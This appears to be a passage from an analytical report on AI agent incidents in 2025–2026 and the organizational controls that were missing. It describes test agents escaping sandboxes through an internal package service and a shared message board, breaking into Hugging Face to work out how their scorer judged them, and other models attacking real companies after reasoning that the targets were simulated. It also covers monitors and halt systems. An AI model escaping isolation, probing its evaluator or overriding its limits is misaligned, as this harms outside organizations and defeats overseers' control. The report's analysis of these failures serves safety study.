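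Suppose that one release in 10,000 causes a serious incident, with or without AI, and that incidents happen independently. The figures below are invented, except for the fourfold increase.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per week | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Expected serious incidents per week | 0.25 | 1 |
| Chance of four or more in a given week | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Chance of at least one such week in a year | 0.7% | 63% |

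Before the increase, a week with four serious incidents would have been very rare. Amazon should now expect such a week in most years, even if no release is riskier than before.

This reading could mean that the AI tools were not at fault, but the organization would still be responsible, because customers would still have four times as many outages. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), an AWS engineer's talk about a pilot with 50 teams, describes how faster coding moves the bottleneck to review. The volume argument also has little bearing on the Kiro incident, where the missing control is known. High volume may explain why somebody eventually ran into the problem, but not why the control was missing.

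To settle the question, Amazon would need to compare serious incidents per 10,000 releases with and without AI assistance, for systems of similar importance and engineers of similar experience. It would also need to compare how long the outages lasted and how many customers they affected, since agents might cause fewer but worse incidents. Counts of commits, or saved code changes, are a poor substitute because a commit can't disrupt customers until somebody releases it. Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools* gives such a count, reporting that six engineers produced 556 commits against a baseline of 96.

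If the normal rate is one serious incident per 10,000 releases and AI assistance doubles it, Amazon would need roughly 240,000 releases with AI assistance and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assessing the risk from inherited permissions would require knowing how often agents have used elevated access without a second approval, how often that caused damage, and how often engineers with the same access caused damage themselves. Amazon has published none of these figures.

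## AI laboratories: test agents that reached real systems in 2026

Amazon let Kiro, its own agent, act with broader permissions than the company expected. AI laboratories face the same risk earlier because they are the first to use the agents they develop, usually in tests before release. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real organizations. Similar cases at Google and Meta became public in August.

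OpenAI and Anthropic know their agents better than any customer could, but they had not made sure that the tests were isolated, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice quickly when they weren't.

### Why the tests depended on isolation

Laboratories test how well a model can attack computers to choose its safeguards before release. In a typical exercise, the model must break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve secret text called a flag. It works in a sandbox, a virtual computer that is supposed to have no contact with outside systems.

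To measure a model's full ability, the laboratory switches off some of the protections that customers' versions have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The sandbox therefore has to provide protection that a released product spreads across several layers.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

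OpenAI gave the agents no direct internet access and meant them to work separately. But they could install software from an internal package service that had its own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested the sandbox, but the service contained flaws nobody knew about. Agents used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

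OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a note for other agents in the package service.
- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy agent activity knocked out the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and the company resumed its tests.
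- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board.
- **11 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems, and staff began stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face. It disclosed its involvement the next day.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop the tests. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so they repaired the service without understanding what its users had been doing. Knight Capital's staff also received a warning that nobody acted on, but they had about 90 minutes before the market opened, while OpenAI had weeks to respond.

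OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. They covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

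Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

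The agents broke in mainly to find out how the test would score them. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. They had found a way to produce the flags, but expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for records on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

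Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI did not pay them. But the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its response and the later intrusion into its own systems. Their evidence about what the agents did is therefore independent, while the account of the company's failures comes from OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They found errors in its analysis and expected that others remained.

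### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and it published them on 30 July. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January 2026. In all four, the model's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but the test environment had a live connection.

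An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open. The agents could get online without defeating any barrier. Checking every connection before the tests and monitoring the runs as they happened would both have helped expose the problem. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person who received an alert could have had time to intervene.

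Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

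In the fourth incident, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. This failed stop was unusual because the agent itself was trying to halt. A misconfiguration kept the command for ending the exercise from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Intended separation | A sandbox without internet access, apart from an internal package service | An outside company's environment, supposedly offline |
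| Check beforehand | OpenAI tested the sandbox but missed flaws in the service | Neither company checked every connection |
| How the problem came to light | An alert about OpenAI's own systems | A review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time until the company noticed | 8 days after the break-in, and nearly 8 weeks after staff saw the first signs | About 3 months for the earliest of the first three cases, and 7 for the January case |

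Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, but it was slow to find them. The two affected organizations it managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions on their own. Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

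The cases at Google and Meta also occurred in tests by Irregular. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) lists both in an audit of public incident reports. Google's Gemini intruded on real systems three times in May and stopped each time after identifying the target as real. Meta's Muse Spark reached a real system in July through a misconfigured environment. Bouke doesn't report who had checked the isolation in either case, or how long it took to notice the problem.

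Three laboratories had trouble in environments from the same supplier. Relying on a specialist may be sensible, but one mistake can affect several customers if each assumes that the supplier has checked the connection. A laboratory can test for itself whether a supposedly offline machine can reach the internet.

### The organization's failure and the model's conduct

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intend). The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. By September it had concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

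The change rested partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through a transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they gave it stronger evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck.

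OpenAI's agents had less excuse, because their instructions specified the permitted method and many of them recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but most of those active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

Both companies also failed to monitor their tests adequately in real time, which is lapsed supervision. The agents' internet connections gave them excess authority, although OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws to use theirs. Neither company meant its tests to touch live systems, but the tests count as premature deployments because routines for limiting and supervising the agents were missing before the harm began. The sighting in late May is especially strong evidence of this for OpenAI, because it came more than six weeks before the break-in.

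Bouke's model of such incidents helps to show why neither side explains the harm alone. For each attempt an agent makes at a task:

chance of reaching an outside system = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it through

If either factor is zero, nothing happens. The agent may also stop safely by reporting that the task is impossible or asking for help. In an example with invented figures, an agent has an impossible task and up to 1,000 attempts, and it tries something outside its limits in 1% of them.

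| Chance of reaching an outside system | Agent never stops | Agent stops safely in 0.9% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation blocks 90% of tries | 63% | 10% |
| Internet connection is open | Over 99% | 53% |

Better isolation and a greater willingness to stop each reduce the risk, and together they reduce it far more. But even the safest combination is inadequate for a laboratory that runs many agents. If 100 agents each had an independent 10% chance of reaching an outside system, at least one would almost certainly reach one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that shared their discoveries were not independent.

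The two factors also affect each other. A persistent agent may keep looking until it finds a weakness, as at OpenAI, while an open connection gives even a clumsy agent access. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. That is probably right for these cases, but isolation does not help when an agent needs the internet for its work. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

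Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

### Impossible tasks and agents that kept going

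Bouke audited 22 incidents reported between January 2025 and September 2026. Most occurred in laboratories' own tests or training, and one was the deletion of a production database in July 2025.

| Finding | Incidents out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The agent had an effect outside its permitted limits | 20 |
| An environment meant to be isolated had an open route to the internet | 19 |
| The report says the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help | 13 |
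| The task could not be completed within its limits | 6 |
| The report does not show whether the task was possible | 9 |

The link between impossible tasks and misconduct is clearest at OpenAI. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, called ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates how much more likely an unsolved task was to come up there:

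(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear on the board. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been solvable, and the figure covers discussion, not attacks. Still, the difference is large, and it arose within one test where the agents had the same sandbox and models. OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up, and that those using the most reasoning effort were the most likely to find the board.

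Before running a test, an organization can remove broken tasks, give agents a working way to report that a task cannot be done, and score that report as an acceptable result. Bouke cites an experiment in which GPT-5 cheated on 54% of contradictory coding tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag the task for a person. Nobody knows how much of this large drop came from the model stopping to flag tasks, because the option may have changed its whole approach, but the option is easy to add.

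The audit has two main weaknesses as evidence about causes. Developers write incident reports because something went wrong, so it is to be expected that the environment did not block the agent in 20 of 22 cases. The reports leave out attempts that failed and agents that stopped when they hit an impossible task. The judgements about whether tasks were possible are also unreliable. A second coder, who read the same reports without seeing the original answers, agreed with those judgements in only 55% of cases, compared with 77% for how the agent had handled stopping.

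### OpenAI's changes and their effect

OpenAI first responded by pausing some training for two weeks. It announced the pause in August, together with a rule for alerts. Monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also required the monitoring that its July tests had lacked, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

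Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that it did not need a similar pause because its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents.

In September, OpenAI's new monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company investigated and fixed the gap. Supervision had improved since July, because the monitors detected the problem and the company stopped work. But the model's isolation had failed again, two months after a failure that had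 become public.

During the pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. A safety case could have exposed the missing monitors in July if it had required someone to show that monitoring covered every test, but it would not necessarily have revealed the unknown flaws in the package service.

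In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let its frontier (most capable) models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A deliberate exercise is a better way to find such weaknesses than an accident, but the result also suggests that ordinary security checks had missed them.

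By November OpenAI had added a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company said it had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

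The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system orders the halt. Under the August rule, detection and checking could take an hour before that, and in July the agents sent an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. OpenAI has since made the pause automatic when a model reaches the internet, so in that case no one has to decide first. A faster halt would have made little difference in July without better detection, because OpenAI did not know for eight days that there was anything to stop. This case does not show whether rehearsed stops reduce accidents in other organizations.

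The evidence that these measures work comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and no public figures compare how often agents escaped before and after the changes. The company made many changes at once while also introducing new models, so even a clear fall in escapes would be hard to attribute to any one change. OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach. In November, California sued the company over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from testing environments, and asked a court to require safeguards. The lawsuit could reveal records of what OpenAI had checked before July, which would be stronger evidence than the company's own account.

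## What catalogues of AI agent incidents show

A single accident can show how an agent caused harm, but not how common such accidents are. Several teams have therefore collected public reports of AI agent incidents and sorted them by type. Their catalogues are a good guide to what can go wrong, but they can't show whether missing routines make accidents more likely, because they contain almost nothing about organizations whose agents caused no harm.

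### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a taxonomy that draws on 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two public repositories that summarize reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. They searched the 3,754 entries for agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and found 950. They then checked each of these against the original reports and excluded 255.

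The researchers read a random 280 of the 2,775 entries they had not picked out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or a quarter of the total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

The taxonomy has 12 "failure modes", which describe how things went wrong between an agent and the people around it, and one incident can involve several. The researchers also rated the agent's autonomy at the moment of failure. They rated it low if a person took part in each step, and high if the agent made and carried out decisions while people only delegated, approved or watched.

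To test the coding, two researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy, so another team using the same definitions would probably label the incidents similarly.

Overall, 242 of the 695 incidents (34.8%) involved high autonomy, but the share differs greatly between modes.

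| Failure mode | Incidents | With high autonomy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention: people see the problem but have no chance to stop it | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Overextended authority: permissions spread beyond their original purpose | 44 | 28 | 64% |
| Limited visibility: users cannot tell what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 50% |
| No effective repair: nobody can undo or correct the harm | 42 | 20 | 48% |
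| Insufficient control: users cannot easily pause or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 | 44% |
| Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop the agent does not work | 42 | 17 | 40% |
| Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 | 35% |
| Unclear role: people do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity | 88 | 25 | 28% |
| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 38 | 25% |
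| Behavioural drift: the agent gradually departs from its role | 56 | 13 | 23% |
| Unclear provenance: users cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 | 18% |
| Unhealthy dependency: users rely on the agent too much | 54 | 5 | 9% |

People had no chance to intervene in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1.3% of the low-autonomy ones. This may be because an agent completes many steps between human decisions, which leaves people less time to react and gives the agent more opportunities to use an old permission for a new purpose.

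By contrast, only 25% of undetected failures occurred at high autonomy. Many of the others were written errors that looked correct, such as invented references in a report that Deloitte produced for the Australian government. Such errors are easier to overlook than a deleted database, so the low share at high autonomy doesn't mean that people supervise autonomous agents well.

Wang and colleagues rightly draw no inference from differences in these counts. The repositories mostly contain incidents that journalists covered, and failures that an organization caught internally rarely appear. The incidents date from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. The 90% figure also follows partly from the definitions, because an agent that acts without a person at each step necessarily leaves fewer chances to step in.

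The modes describe what users could do, so they don't identify which routine an organization lacked. For example, the PocketOS deletion is classified as "no timely intervention" because it took nine seconds, although narrower permissions could have prevented it. The high-autonomy group also combines agents whose plans a person approved in advance with agents that only reported afterwards, so the counts can't show whether approval helps.

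Wang and colleagues go beyond their data in one claim, that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails. They base this on all 12 failure modes appearing at both levels of autonomy, but a catalogue that contains only failures cannot show whether less autonomous agents fail less often.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collects 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. It separates events in which somebody suffered actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible, and the two kinds become public in very different ways.

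| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that somebody responsibly disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures with no attacker are the most relevant to missing routines. Some involved agents that ran destructive commands or published material nobody had told them to publish. A generative AI system itself acted in only 38 of the 92, and 34 of those caused real harm. Another 44 involved systems without generative AI, mostly physical machines, and in the remaining ten the AI system did not itself act.

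Tests of agent security can miss accidents that involve no attacker. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a public test with 1,054 cases, and found that in every case an attacker plants an instruction. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a live database while trying to fix an ordinary fault.

Among the registry's 336 records in which a generative system acted, the share with real harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Greater autonomy may not fully explain this increase, because the records of autonomous agents also include far more events from actual use and far fewer discoveries by researchers. Kumar and colleagues' counts make it possible to separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of this difference in sources.

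| | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Share with real harm | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Share that are attacks in use or failures with no attacker | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |
| Of those, number with real harm | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Of disclosed flaws and demonstrations, number with real harm | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

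At every level of autonomy, most events in actual use caused harm, while very few of the researchers' discoveries did. The rise from 8% to 54% therefore comes almost entirely from differences in the mix of these records. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the figures for the full catalogue as if each group had the same mix, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

This adjustment does not prove that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents cause more accidents, they will also produce more records from actual use, and holding the mix of records constant will hide that effect. The difference in the mix might just as well exist because security researchers prefer to test widely available assistants. The registry's data can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include how many agents of each kind were running.

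A few prolific sources can change the totals. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%.

The registry contains even less about precautions. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a control worked, and no record establishes which tools the agent could use. Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report controls that work. A company has little to announce when a permission limit blocks a deletion, so even complete records of public incidents would make controls look less effective than they are.

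A second reviewer checked every label, but they could see the first reviewer's decisions, so the study has no independent measure of agreement. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, 67 of them with coding agents. It attributes 27 to unchecked authority, meaning the agent took a high-impact action without a confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would have required. It attributes only 8 to agents breaking a user's explicit rule. Among 72 incidents in actual use, data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

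These figures fit the accidents at Replit and PocketOS, but coding agents may be prominent in the catalogues partly because programmers tend to report faults in public. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), another study of coding agents, takes its real-world failures from users' complaints on the software platform GitHub. Wang and colleagues' taxonomy and the registry also overlap. Both include the Replit deletion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their incidents were separate.

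### Whether accidents have several causes

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) tried to connect incidents to the controls that organizations need. Their framework has four layers: control of a single agent, interactions between agents, human supervision, and engineering operations such as staged releases and rollback. They assigned each of 62 incidents to a primary layer and recorded any other layers that contributed.

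Control of the single agent was the primary layer in 52 of the 62 incidents (84%), but 51 of the 62 (82%) involved at least one other layer. Of the 52 incidents that began with a single agent, 36 also involved human supervision and 43 involved engineering operations. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that a company cannot rely on guardrails around each agent alone.

That advice is sensible, but the 82% figure is weak support for it. With hindsight, almost any accident seems to involve several missing controls. The researchers did not apply the same coding to agents that worked without trouble, so nobody knows how many successful deployments had weaknesses in several layers.

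The coding is also less reliable than in the Carnegie Mellon study. Language models did the initial coding, and the first author settled disagreements. Agreement (kappa) was 0.83 between two differently worded prompts given to one model, but 0.643 between that model and one from another company. After reviewing the second model's disagreements, the first author added 13 incidents and later removed one, a large change for a final sample of 62.

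Telukunta and colleagues were testing their own framework, and one of their predictions failed. They had expected many incidents to have a primary cause in human supervision or interactions between agents, but only 9 did. They report this and explain that their coding rule assigns each incident to the earliest layer that could have interrupted it, which favours causes in the single agent. The results therefore depend strongly on the coding method. Many of the incidents were also attacks, which further limits what they show about accidents.

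Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, examined what people believed would limit their agents, using 30 episodes reconstructed from public complaints about the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 3 episodes, a control failed even though the user understood it correctly. One user had written rules to stop Gemini CLI from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice.

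A more common problem, in 17 episodes, was that users could not see what an existing control covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project folder. The software loaded them only when the agent opened a file with a particular tool, so the rules had no effect when the agent edited files another way. A corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed.

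In 16 of the 30 episodes, the user noticed the problem only after damage had occurred, and no report described a user noticing before the action began. Yan's selection partly explains this, because she included only episodes in which an agent appeared to cross a boundary, or in which an attempt to stop it or recover failed. Someone who spotted a dangerous command in time would probably not have filed a complaint that met these criteria. Yan also coded the episodes alone and was still finding new kinds of technical failure when she stopped, so her counts do not show how common each problem is.

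Her examples still matter for measuring how prepared an organization is. A company could truthfully report that it had rules against deletion and had checked that they were active, yet have no protection. Trying a deletion in a test copy would be better evidence than the list of rules.

### Vendor surveys

Surveys can reach organizations whose accidents never become public. Several in 2026 produced alarming figures:

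- ServiceNow, which sells business software, found that 88% of UK firms had experienced an "agentic security incident" in the past year, according to Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*.
- In a Harris Poll survey for the AI company Dataiku, 31% of 685 chief information officers in eight countries had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. In the UK the figure was 53%, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026).
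- A survey by EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, as Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports.
- The debugging company Undo surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies. In the previous six months, 81% had experienced a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*.

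The survey questions differ too much to combine the answers into a single rate. An agent reading one file outside its scope might count in one survey, while the question in another is about effects on the business. An outage "linked to" a coding tool may have had a different main cause. Respondents may not know what happened either. Only 49% of the British officers in Dataiku's survey could provide an audit trail of what an agent had done, which raises doubts about how accurately they could identify its violations.

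Vendors also have a reason to choose questions that make their products look necessary. Undo sells debugging tools, and its survey found that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 writing code. Dataiku's executives used their survey results to argue that companies need to manage agents better. The figures may still be accurate, but independent researchers would need the full questionnaires and samples to assess them.

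Even an accurate answer would depend on how many agents a company runs. Suppose every agent has an independent 1% chance of causing an incident each year. The chance of at least one incident is:

1 − 0.99<sup>number of agents</sup>

If each agent independently had a 1% chance of causing an incident, a company with 37 agents would have a 31% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 211 agents would have an 88% chance. Large adopters may therefore report more incidents in surveys only because they have more agents.

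### What the records leave out

The same problem affects public catalogues. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count combines three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents that someone records

A rising count could come from any of the three. Their main example is conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimated that such conversations grew from 4 million to 12 million over the same period. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew more slowly, from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the proportion with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough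 and apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, but they show how a count of incidents can rise while the average use becomes safer.

The share of incidents that reaches a database also changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, says that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes individual failures less newsworthy. It suggests that underreporting now has a much larger effect. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares companies' disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

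The catalogues leave out what each organization had in place before its accident, which is their most serious omission for the theory of premature deployment. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 companies permanently lose data through an agent in a year and that 90 of them had never tested their backups. This would be evidence that skipping the test contributed to the losses only if a smaller share of the companies that lost nothing had skipped it.

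| | If 9,000 of 10,000 companies never tested | If 5,000 of 10,000 never tested |
|---|---|---|
| Losses among companies that never tested | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 90 of 5,000 (1.8%) |
| Losses among companies that had tested | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 5,000 (0.2%) |
| Ratio of the two risks | 1 | 9 |

Both columns show the same accident records, with 90 accidents at companies that never tested and 10 at companies that did. Yet testing makes no difference in one column, while companies that never tested have nine times the risk in the other. The existing catalogues could at best supply the two accident counts, not the number of companies in each group.

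Telukunta and colleagues scored the maturity of controls in 35 companies' public deployments, but they did not connect the scores to accidents. All 35 fell in the lowest of five bands, and 28 had identical scores on every layer, so the scores could hardly predict which companies would have accidents. The researchers also treated a lack of public evidence as a lack of capability, so some of these companies may have better controls than they have disclosed.

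### A dataset that could test the theory

A better study would follow many organizations, starting before any of them has had an accident and including those that never have one.

| Information | When to collect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routines | At the start and at regular intervals | Date and result of the last test restoration |
| Amount and type of use | Continuously | Number of actions by agents that can delete live data |
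| Accidents and near misses | As they happen | A deletion, or an attempt that a permission limit blocked |
| Other differences | At the start | Company size, model, staff experience and importance of the system |

Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. Researchers could apply this by asking how many of the companies whose agents can delete live data lose data permanently each year. They could then compare companies that had recently restored a backup with those that had not. If the annual risks were 1% and 3%, they would need about 770 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

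Well-prepared companies may also have better engineers, who prevent accidents in other ways. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) includes a formula for how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio *R*, it is:

*R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

To fully explain a threefold difference, a hidden factor would have to make both poor preparation and data loss at least about 5.4 times as likely. Comparing types of accident would provide another check. Practice at restoring backups cannot prevent leaks of confidential files, so if companies that practised also had fewer leaks, general competence would be a more likely explanation for their lower rate of data loss than the drills.

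Whoever classifies the accidents should not know which routines each company had, because that knowledge could influence the classification. Near misses also need a common definition, since they would show whether a company avoided harm because its controls worked or because its agents never attempted anything dangerous.

Researchers could run a cheaper study by matching each company that has had an accident to several similar companies that have not, then comparing their permission lists, test results and release records from before the accident date. This would require far fewer companies, but many of them may not have kept those records, and the companies with the worst accidents may refuse to share them.

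Current reporting laws are unlikely to supply this information. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law and, from 2027, New York's apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models. *Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends working directly with the organizations that deploy AI, which have the audit records and can count uneventful actions as well as harmful ones.

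## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody appears to have collected such data yet, so the best evidence about missing routines comes from a few well-described accidents. The table below compares them by failure type.

"Documented" means that an official inquiry, the organization itself or a first-hand account describes the failure, and nobody seriously contests it. "Disputed" means that the sources disagree, rely on anonymous employees or can be read two ways. "Absent" means that published accounts contain no evidence of the failure, though perhaps nobody looked for it. The marks don't show how much of the harm each failure caused.

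| Case | Lapsed supervision | Excess authority | Uncontrolled change | Failed stop | Failed recovery | Lost informal check | Time from first wrong action to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Documented | Disputed | Documented | Disputed | Absent | Absent | No halt before impact |
| Pittsburgh hospital, 2002 | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Documented | Documented | No halt on record |
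| Ontario hospital, 2024 | Absent | Documented | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not published |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Absent | Absent | About 45 minutes |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not published |
| Replit, 2025 | Documented | Documented | Documented | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Not published |
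| PocketOS, 2026 | Documented | Documented | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Finished in 9 seconds |
| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Disputed | Documented | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not published |
| Amazon's shopping site, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Not published |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Documented | Documented | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Absent | 8 days from the break-in |
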